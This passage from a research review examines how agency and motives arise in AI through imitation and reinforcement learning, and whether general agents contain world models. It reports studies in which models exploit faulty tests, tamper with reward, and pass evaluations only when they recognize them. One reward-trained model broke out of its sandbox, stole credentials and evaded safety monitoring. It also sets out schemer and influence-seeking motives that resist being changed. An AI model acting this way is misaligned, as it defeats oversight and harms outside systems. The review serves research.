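Byrnes also doubts that people imitate the way language models do. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) calls the models' method "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A model that has learned to predict a sentence in some context will produce that sentence in the same context. A person who hears an odd remark may ask what it means instead of repeating it. People have to turn what they hear into their own movements, and they usually need a reason to.

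Schmied explains the first planners by cultural selection. People copy those who succeed, so habits that happen to serve a goal gain status and spread, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Suppose 1% of a population stores food for the winter, and copying raises the ratio of storers to non-storers by 10% each generation. Storers would become the majority after about 49 generations, without any of them needing to plan. A modern example is the role of startup founder, which people can adopt along with its story about pursuing a goal and its useful habits, such as asking for help.

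Selection of this kind works well for storing food, because generations can try slightly different ways of doing it. It works less well for projects that succeed quickly and have no precedent. Americans landed on the Moon eight years after their president set the goal, without copying the survivors of thousands of earlier attempts. They had learned most of their skills from other people, but they had to combine them in a new way.

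To separate imitation from invention, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He doesn't expect to find new sciences inside. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and their errors would pile up unless that decision depended on what works. A reader objected that this would only show that the models are poor imitators, since a perfect imitation of people would include their ability to invent. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to apply it to a new subject.

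Byrnes was writing in February 2026 about the models of that time, and it is hard to say what would prove him wrong other than examining the models' internals. Another reader described a coding agent that had run its own analysis and reached conclusions nobody knew. Byrnes doesn't count a discovery as a real departure from the training data if other people can understand it as soon as they read it. This standard excludes many useful findings, but it would not exclude a proof that takes experts weeks to absorb.

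### Learning alone

One of Schmied's readers pointed out that a person shut away alone with some playing cards and instructions for solitaire would still improve at the game, with nobody to imitate. Schmied agreed and said this was his point. People can learn alone when they see the results quickly, but otherwise they have to copy others.

He may be conceding more than he intends. A solitaire player who starts to imagine two moves and compare where they lead will probably win more often, and so keep doing it. The player has then learned from reward to plan at least a few moves ahead, and might try the same thing on longer problems. When another reader proposed a loop of this kind, Schmied asked what the reasoning in it was, and how a plan could exist before reward had strengthened it. Ruthenis's eight steps are an attempt to answer those questions.

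Solitaire can't settle whether planning can arise on its own, because an adult player already has years of habits copied from other people, including the habit of thinking before acting. A network that learns from reward alone has nobody to copy. Marks and colleagues mention networks that became superhuman at chess and Go without seeing any human games, and they accept that this kind of agency doesn't come from human characters. But those systems used a hand-written search, so networks that learn games without one are a better test.

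### When a copied routine becomes an algorithm

Suppose a text contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the beginning of a worked answer. Marks and colleagues use this example to show that predicting the rest requires a method for multiplying. A network could memorize all 81,000 products of a three-digit and a two-digit number, but there are 810 billion products of two six-digit numbers. If the network also gets those right, it has learned an algorithm, even though it learned by imitating people who do arithmetic.

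The same can happen with planning. People often write down a goal, list some options, think through what each would lead to, and revise the one that looks best. A model that copies this routine and predicts the consequences accurately is running a planning loop. If the routine also works for goals and situations that the text never described, it works as general-purpose search. Marks and colleagues call the ability to simulate characters a kind of "meta-agency", because a network can combine it with different goals and beliefs. A simple core of agency could therefore develop through imitation, although Schmied thinks imitation makes such a core unnecessary.

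Where a routine came from may still affect how it fails. A copied routine could include common human mistakes, and it might work badly on problems that people rarely write about. Researchers could test this by giving a model tasks on which the usual human way of planning goes wrong, and checking whether it makes the same errors even when it has the information to avoid them. Success would be harder to interpret, because a system that learns by prediction isn't limited to the skill of those it learned from. janus pointed to the Decision Transformer, a network that can act well after learning from random sequences of actions. It can learn which actions tend to come before good outcomes and then continue a sequence that leads to one.

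Schmied accepts a milder version of his view. He grants that people can imagine having their dream job, be motivated by it, and work backwards to the steps that would get them there, so something like general planning does develop from social habits. He still rejects the idea that the general planner comes first and social life merely distorts it. He also doesn't think copied goals are permanent. People often start out with high ideals and come to care more about comfort and power as they get older, and he expects that feedback from the world could change an AI system's goals in a similar way.

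## What reinforcement learning selects and what it adds

A model that has learned from human text can imitate both people who do a job properly and people who cheat at it. Reinforcement learning then makes some of this behaviour more common. To predict which motives result, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris ask which ones would cause behaviour that training reinforces, regardless of the mechanism inside the network. They call this the behavioural selection model and set it out most fully in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025).

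### Motives that cause their own selection

The model's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, any computation in a network that influences the network's actions. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would change what the network does in many situations, and training selects a pattern by increasing its influence. A motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the network predicts will lead to some result. The result can be high reward, a distant goal, or something as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use motives only to describe and predict behaviour, so their model is compatible with the network being a single planner, a set of shards or an imitated character.

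Their main example is an agent that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of tests the code passes plus a rating from a reward model, a second network that judges answers. A simplified version of their causal graph is

code → tests passed and rating → reward → influence after training → long-term results

Reward leads to influence because reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that produced the rewarded code. One can judge how well a motive would do in training by finding its target on the graph and checking whether pursuing that target also increases the motive's influence.

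Very different motives do equally well in training. An agent that wants reward does whatever training reinforces, since only reward gives a motive influence in this simple graph. Mallen and Shlegeris call it a "fitness-seeker", a class that also includes agents that want influence after training for its own sake. Their "schemer" wants a long-term result, such as a world full of paperclips, and earns as much reward as it can now to gain the influence it will need later. An agent may instead have a "kludge", a mixture of drives such as those to pass tests, please the reward model and exploit faulty tests. If these drives have the right strengths, together they produce the behaviour that earns the most reward, even if the agent never considers reward itself.

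Training strengthens some motives only while the agent lacks certain abilities. Suppose a coding agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. While it can't edit the file, it has to write good code to raise the number, so training strengthens the motive. Once it learns to edit the file, it can raise the number without raising the reward that training uses, and the motive stops gaining influence.

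The motive the developers intended may not be among those that earn the most reward. If one of the tests is wrong, an agent that wants to write correct code fails it, while an agent that wants to pass tests writes whatever code passes and earns more reward. Developers can correct the test. They can also tell the agent during training that exploiting tests is allowed, so that following instructions and earning reward no longer conflict.

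### Two motives that earn the same reward

Suppose each coding task has ten tests and gives one point for every test passed. One agent wants reward, and another wants its motives to keep their influence after training. Both write code that passes all ten tests, the first to get the reward and the second because its motives would lose influence if it scored badly. Each gets 10 points, and their training records look the same.

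The developers then give the agent a different task. They tell it, truthfully, that it will get 10 points for writing the code as usual and 100 points for deleting the project's documentation. They add that if a model deletes the documentation, they will try to train that tendency out of it. The reward-seeker deletes the documentation, while the influence-seeker writes the code as usual, giving up 90 points to avoid being changed.

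Mallen and Shlegeris call such an experiment an "honest test". It can expose a reward-seeker, but passing it is weak evidence of good motives, because a schemer and an agent that cares about the project would both leave the documentation alone.

The difference matters more once the system is in use. A schemer would probably try to gain power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a fitness-seeker to keep following whatever incentives it finds, which makes it easier to control, though not safe. A kludge could behave much as it did in training or quite differently, depending on its drives.

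Kludges have a disadvantage when training covers many kinds of task. An agent with narrow drives may have none that fits a new environment, even if it can work out what would earn reward there. Training then strengthens more general motives, such as wanting reward. LawrenceC similarly argues that fewer stand-ins for reward survive as tasks become more varied. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one drive for each could be enough.

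### What decides between equally fit motives

When several motives earn the same reward, the reward doesn't determine which one the model develops. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "implicit priors" for everything else that makes a motive more or less likely, including what the model learned in pretraining. They compare this to Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis that starts out very unlikely can remain unlikely even after some evidence in its favour.

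Suppose a pretrained model is 100 times as likely to write honest code as to exploit a faulty test, and each training episode raises the odds of the exploit by 1%. After 100 episodes, honest code is still about 37 times as likely. The two become equally likely after about 463 episodes. Training also can't strengthen an exploit that the model never produces. Mallen and Shlegeris think this is why many current models finish training without learning some ways of cheating.

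Other priors favour different motives. A single general motive may take fewer weights to store than a long list of drives, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Narrow drives are faster, because the network doesn't have to work out how the present task serves a distant goal. A schemer that only has to seek reward in training might also lose its distant goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker.

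Mallen and Shlegeris also mention that there are far more possible long-term goals than kinds of fitness-seeking, so a randomly chosen motive would more likely belong to a schemer. One reader objected that such counting is worthless without knowing which goals a network tends to learn. The objection is a good one, because far more possible networks memorize their training data than generalize from it, yet training often finds one that generalizes.

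Developers also select models by testing them before release and changing the training if they dislike the results. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this works against a reward-seeker, because an honest test can reveal the motive that earned it high scores. A schemer has a reason to pass the tests, so careless testing could favour schemers. If developers keep adjusting training until a model passes, they may also end up with one that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

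The model works least well if early accidents have lasting effects. An agent that gets caught cheating a few times at the start of training may never try a subtler form of cheating that would have been rewarded. Predicting its motives would then require a step-by-step history of its training, which is closer to how Turner and Ruthenis approach the problem. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen adds that the model leaves out AI systems' reflection on their own motives, and that this reflection might be the main influence on those motives. The selection model is therefore more useful for listing the motives that a training process allows than for predicting which of them will develop.

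### Evidence that reward can change motives

Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target leaves open how often training produces a system that pursues reward anyway. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

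grader gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader likes them) − (rate if the grader dislikes them)

If one copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. The opposing authority matters because mere exposure to a lot of text about comprehensions might make a model use them more often, and a model disposed to please its developers would follow the leadership instead.

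Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of a model from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the gap between two other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. The model's honesty also became more dependent on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept the promise in the late version than in the early one.

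To check the method, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In another case they describe, a user asked a model for a random odd number, stray data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

These results show that reinforcement learning can increase the influence of beliefs about reward. The measure isn't designed to distinguish a reward-seeker, which pursues reward for its own sake, from a schemer, which pursues it as a means to something else, so a large gap could come from either.

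Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran a separate experiment at Anthropic to examine how far a learned habit of cheating can spread. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes how they trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 environments from real training runs. They knew the model could exploit these environments, sometimes earning reward without doing the task as intended. They wanted to know what such a run might produce if a developer did little to prevent cheating.

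The model learned to cheat during training. In simulated security tests, it then broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and evade safety monitoring. Its written reasoning in these cases focused heavily on satisfying the grader or getting a high score. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack.

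In tests with no clear grader and no harmful shortcut to a high score, the model appeared well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the current task. They conclude that it seeks reward within each episode, which makes it a reward-seeker rather than a schemer in Mallen and Shlegeris's terms. Under the persona selection model, the wider misbehaviour might come from a change in the character the AI plays, but a generally malicious character should also have misbehaved when it had no reward to gain.

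The comparison with the earlier version strongly suggests that the training caused the attacks, but it doesn't by itself separate the effect of learning to cheat from that of further reinforcement learning, which could also make a model more persistent. The good behaviour is hard to interpret too, because ordinary alignment tests barely revealed any problem with this model. Motives can also depend on the setting. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an earlier Anthropic model that cared about exploiting rewards when it wrote code but behaved well in chat.

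### Whether reward adds skills

Reinforcement learning makes models better at tasks that take many steps. Schmied's account of agency as imitation fits well if this training only brings out habits that the model had already copied, but it is incomplete if the training creates planning skills.

The best-known evidence for new skills comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers describe a model called R1-Zero. They took a pretrained model, skipped the usual training on example solutions, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared the reward r of each answer with those of the whole group:

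A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, A is about 1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one.

During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one stage, it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often while reconsidering solutions. In one answer, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote that it had had an "aha moment", and started over. Nobody had shown it how to do this during reinforcement learning, but it had been pretrained on a great deal of human text, and people often correct themselves in writing.

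Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether trained models can solve problems that their base models can't. They let each model try a problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, then

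pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 30%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would have a 92% chance of solving each one, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In one training run,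 single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The model had given valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They also found that the base model gave high probabilities to solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model even when both had many attempts.

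These results suggest that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. But reliability matters a lot for an agent, because small improvements at each step make a large difference over a long task. Even if a less reliable model knows how to perform each step, an observer would reasonably say that only a model that completes them all can do the task.

### The habits a model starts with

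Differences between base models help explain why the same training works much better on some than on others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can reach 32 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

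Before reinforcement learning began, Qwen already checked results, abandoned failing approaches, set subgoals, and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. These habits cover much of what a planning loop does. After Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on examples of the habits, it caught up with Qwen during reinforcement learning. Examples that contained the habits but had wrong answers worked just as well. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders didn't help, so Llama's improvement wasn't simply due to having more room to write.

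Llama also caught up after further pretraining on mathematical web pages that the researchers had selected for these habits. This resembles what Schmied describes, in which people supply the routine and reward makes it effective. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two.

*Select and Improve* (2026) distinguishes choosing a strategy from having one. Its experiments used problems that a model could solve by reasoning forwards or backwards, with one direction better suited to each type. Models that had seen only one direction carried their skill over to longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning. Reinforcement learning did not give them the strategy they lacked. A model that had seen both directions learned to choose the better one for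 each problem.

DeepSeek's formula helps explain why. If all 16 answers to a question fail, each reward equals the average, so A is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 0.16% chance of producing a success in a group of 16, so it learns very little from the problems where it most needs a new idea.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of teaching to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model to imitate a teacher's reasoning on about 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) by an average of 9.8 percentage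 points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the teacher's examples, lowered it by 0.5 points.

### Longer training and new procedures

Some of the negative results may come from stopping training too early. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instruction following. They periodically reset the reference model that limits how far training can move the model, which let it keep improving. Scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. But these scores measure single attempts, so they don't show what the original model could have done with hundreds of attempts. The model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before the experiment began.

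*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a smaller effect. When training continued for 2,000 steps after progress appeared to stop, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30% to 41%, which the paper describes as a modest gain in reasoning. Much of the earlier improvement had come from presenting answers in the right format. The paper also examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 with 64 attempts at each.

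The clearest evidence that reward can produce something new comes from an experiment in which researchers knew all of the model's training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small network on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". They then rewarded the network for reducing a long string to a particular letter, and limited the length of its output. On harder problems, the limit was too short for the network to apply the rules one at a time.

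The network learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a" without writing "bc" in between. Such shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about 12,500 the network used them more often than the original rules. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network had solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

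Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another version of the network to imitate all of its own answers that earned reward, which worked less well than reinforcement learning. This version improved faster at first but soon stopped improving, and it used many invalid shortcuts. A successful answer can contain a bad step, and imitation copies that step too. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that appear more often in the failures.

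What the network could learn still depended on its pretraining. It developed shortcuts only if it had seen long runs of simplifying steps in pretraining, and seeing the same proportion scattered among other steps was not enough. But it had never seen the shortcuts themselves, so reward did more than bring out a complete strategy the network had already learned.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the language model Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits. They first taught it to remove one part of a circuit at a time. It solved 39 of 40 problems that it could finish this way within the length limit, but few longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27 of 40 of the longer problems at the easiest level and 4 of 40 at the hardest, with 16 attempts each. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training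 had never required.

The length limit restricts what this result proves, because the model already knew the individual steps and might have solved the longer circuits if it had been allowed to write more. It did learn something real, which was how to do several steps at once. But this is the reverse of the development Ruthenis describes, in which reactions develop into planning, because here a step-by-step procedure became something closer to a single reaction.

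The 2026 results therefore support a position between the two original ones. Reinforcement learning can combine copied steps into procedures that nobody demonstrated, but it works poorly when the model lacks the steps or almost never succeeds. Most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones and from problems whose answers a computer can check, so it is less certain how much reward adds in larger systems that train for longer on open-ended work.

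### Why developers train for agency

Developers deliberately train models to act, so agency doesn't have to appear by accident. They do this because users want agents and it makes business sense to supply them, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The writer Gwern made a more general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was responding to the proposal that people could avoid the dangers of agents by building only tools, which give answers and leave the actions to people. Holden Karnofsky, who helped popularize the idea, used Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to follow it. Gwern thinks that agents will outcompete such tools, partly because people slow them down. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and AI makes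 the rest s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

With h at one half, an AI system that works ten times faster speeds up the job by a factor of only 1.8, and an infinitely fast one by a factor of 2. Companies can remove this limit by removing the person. People may also stop adding much. In chess tournaments where people and programs played as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders, but from around 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting mistakes made by their opponents' human players.

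Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose what to look at, which experiments to run and how long to think. Suppose a system has to find the lowest of 1,024 settings at which a machine works. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it needs only 10 tests, because each one halves the possibilities, whereas it would need about a thousand to be certain if it had to choose them all in advance. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by giving an answer and doing nothing else, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

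This last point concerns the best possible agent, which training may not find. As Gwern notes, the agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. He also calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", and developers of language models usually avoid starting from scratch by pretraining them. Tools may also remain the better choice where mistakes have serious consequences or the law requires a person to decide.

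Companies have an economic reason to want systems that can finish long tasks without help. This doesn't mean they want systems with lasting goals of their own, since a customer would usually prefer an agent that takes its goal from the latest instructions. But long tasks are harder to grade. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that rewarding only the intended behaviour will become more difficult as companies train on harder work, and every flaw in the reward favours motives other than the intended one.

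## Whether general ability requires learning and a world model inside the network

Training on longer and more varied work may change what a network contains as well as its motives. Ruthenis's eight steps depend on the claim that a network that does well in enough different environments must contain both a world model and a learning process, which adapts its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. These two requirements are easier to examine than the rest of his story, and researchers have proved a version of the claim about world models.

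### Learning with frozen weights

A network can adapt without changing its weights if it carries information from one moment to the next. A recurrent network does this with a list of numbers, its hidden state h, which it updates at every step:

h_new = f(h_old, o, a, r)

Here o is what the network observes, a is its last action and r is the last reward. Training determines f, which then stays fixed. The hidden state keeps changing, and the next action depends on it, so two copies of one network can behave differently after different experiences. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses the text or events in its context instead, so its copies can also behave differently after different experiences.

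A system with frozen weights needs very little memory to adapt. Suppose a player faces two slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and one that pays out 25%, and the better machine changes from one session to the next. A player with no memory wins half the time on average. A player with one bit of memory can stay with a machine after a win and switch after a loss, which puts it on the better machine 75% of the time and wins 62.5% of the time. A player that counts the wins on each machine can get close to 75%. The one-bit rule adapts to each session but is as simple as any other heuristic, so adapting with frozen weights is only weak evidence of an inner optimizer.

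Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks by reward on many problems of this kind, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. With their weights frozen, the networks then handled new machines about as well as algorithms people had designed for the purpose. In one version with eleven machines, the eleventh paid badly, but the size of its payment revealed which of the others paid best. The network learned to try this machine first, giving up some reward to get information. However, the eleventh machine worked the same way in every problem, so the network could have learned a fixed two-step routine during training.

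DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), could handle a much wider range of tasks. It trained in a simulated three-dimensional world on billions of tasks with different goals and hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. Given several attempts at a new task with its weights frozen, the agent experimented, remembered the results and improved about as quickly as human players. This comes close to Ruthenis's second milestone, in which a network adjusts by trial and error in ways it has not already stored. But all the tasks used the same kinds of objects and rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the adjustment was new.

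### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, worked out how inner learning could operate in a simple case. They gave small transformers prompts of paired numbers, x and y. In each prompt, y was a different linear function of x, and the transformer had to predict y for a new x.

With one-dimensional inputs, an ordinary learner could start with the guess y = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error over all N pairs. Its estimate of the slope would be

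w = (η / N) × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)

Suppose the step size η is 0.4 and the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4). Then w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. If the pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 6) instead, w is 3 and the prediction is 9. Both predictions are correct, and only the examples changed.

Attention lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its prompt. In a simplified linear form, it can predict the y value for a new x by adding up the known y values, each weighted by how closely its x matches the new one. Von Oswald and colleagues set a transformer's weights by hand to do this, then trained a one-layer transformer from scratch and found that it made almost the same predictions. Deeper networks behaved like a faster version of gradient descent that also transforms the data between steps. Training had therefore produced a learning algorithm that nobody had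 written into the network.

It is doubtful whether large language models learn from their prompts in this way. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi point out that the order of the examples in a prompt affects a language model's answers, whereas the sum above is the same in any order. They also found that prompting a real language model with examples changed its output probabilities differently from training it on the same examples. In many cases a model may use the examples only to recognize a task it already knows. For example, two English sentences with French translations are enough to indicate that the task is translation, but far too few to learn French from.

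Later work makes the comparison with training more general but also shows its limits. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that adding context to a prompt can have exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as changing some of the block's weights. They also describe how this implied change builds up as the context gets longer, rather like successive steps of training. The basic identity is simple. If a weight matrix W acts on an input a, and the context changes that input to a + d, then

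W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ / aᵀa) a

This is true for any d, including one that comes from useless or misleading context. The identity shows that context can have the same effect as a change in weights, but not that the change is an improvement.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) address Ruthenis's claim more directly in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained small transformers on families of related tasks. With few tasks in the family, a network behaved as if it had memorized them all and only needed to identify the current one. With many tasks, it behaved more as if it were applying a general method that also works on new tasks. Under some conditions, longer training moved it back towards memorizing. Variety therefore makes a network more likely to learn while it runs, but the strength of this effect depends on how hard the tasks are to memorize and how long training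 lasts.

### Whether inner learning amounts to a goal

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a transformer that runs gradient descent is arguably a mesa-optimizer whose mesa-objective is to fit the examples in its prompt. But this objective affects only the prediction. The transformer doesn't seek out easier examples or try to affect the next prompt. If it runs only one step of gradient descent, it computes a weighted sum without comparing alternatives.

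The network that plays the slot machines is closer to having a goal, because it acts and its actions tend to increase the reward reported to it. An experimenter could send it false reports that make the worse machine appear to pay more. If the network switches to that machine, its behaviour depends on the reports and not on the money. But a simple habit of returning to whichever machine last appeared to pay could produce the same switch. An inner learner, like a planner, could also take its target from each new task, so learning while running doesn't require a lasting goal.

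### The world-model theorem

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps looking around can react to what it sees, so it may not need an internal representation to predict what will happen. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that a generally competent agent must know how its environment works.

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe completely. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these transition probabilities never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of all the transition probabilities.

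The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomizing. A goal can require something now, at the next step or eventually. It can also combine requirements in a sequence, such as reaching a ledge, then picking up a key, then opening a door, or offer alternatives, such as opening the door or finding another way out. A goal's depth is the number of requirements in its longest sequence.

The assumption about competence is that for every goal of depth n or less,

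P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Nothing in the assumption concerns how the agent was trained or whether it plans.

The theorem establishes that the agent's choices are enough to estimate every transition probability P, with an error of at most

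√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a jump succeeds half the time and δ is 0.1. At a goal depth of 2, the error bound is 0.75, which is useless because guessing 50% is never off by more than 0.5. The bound falls to 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.024 at 1,001. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the bound at a depth of 1,001 is still only 0.07. An agent that can achieve very long goals must therefore contain accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails at them.

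Rare events are an exception. If an event happens once in 1,000 attempts, the error bound at a depth of 101, with δ still at 0.1, is about 0.005. The agent could treat the event as impossible and be off by only 0.001, well within the bound.

### How to extract the model

The proof describes a way to question the agent. Suppose a jump from one ledge to another succeeds 70% of the time. The questioner gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press left first and then succeed in at most k of its next ten jumps, or press right first and then succeed in more than k. The agent's first press shows which alternative it favours.

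The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A sufficiently competent agent therefore presses right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. From these choices, the questioner can infer that about seven jumps in ten succeed without watching any. Goals that involve more jumps give a finer estimate, so the bound falls as the depth increases. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces the whole model.

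A revised version of *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent learned from a record of random wandering. At every depth, it failed completely on some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the questioning procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to achieve deeper goals.

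The result depends on goals that extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues also prove that if we know only that an agent chooses optimally for goals about the very next step, no procedure can recover even a partial model from it. For example, when such an agent picks one of two buttons, we learn that this button is at least as likely to work as the other, but not how likely either is to work.

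Having many goals matters too, because a policy for a single goal gives only limited information about the environment. In the test environment, a fixed policy for one goal chooses one of five actions in each of 20 states. There are 5²⁰ such policies, so knowing which one the agent follows provides at most about 46 bits, while a complete model of an environment this size can involve 1,900 independent probabilities. A network that plays one game towards one goal may represent much of the game, but its choices alone don't prove that it represents all the rules.

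*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The method requires this limit because an agent that flipped a coin between the two alternatives would always do at least half as well as the best possible agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough for an agent that doesn't randomize. The questioner could ask the agent to choose between a run of successful jumps and a run of failures. If jumps succeed 70% of the time, three successes in a row are more likely than one failure (34% against 30%), but four in a row are less likely (24%). The questioner can infer from an optimal agent's answers to these two questions that the probability is between 68% and 72%.

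The theorem applies even when the agent can't see which state it is in, because these goals have no time limit. After its first press, the agent can move at random until it has made enough jumps, so only the first press requires knowledge of the world. The goals refer to the true state, and the agent may achieve them without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, it might not need a world model.

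### What the theorem leaves open

The change of title from "need" to "contain" suits the result, which shows that the agent's policy contains the information but not that the agent uses it to plan. A questioner could extract the jump's success rate from an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and history, although the table never predicts a jump or compares two plans. A real network is much too small to store such a table, so it probably has to represent the rules more compactly. This argument is plausible, but it is separate from the theorem. Showing that a network uses a world model requires looking inside it, as researchers did when they found a transition model in a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban.

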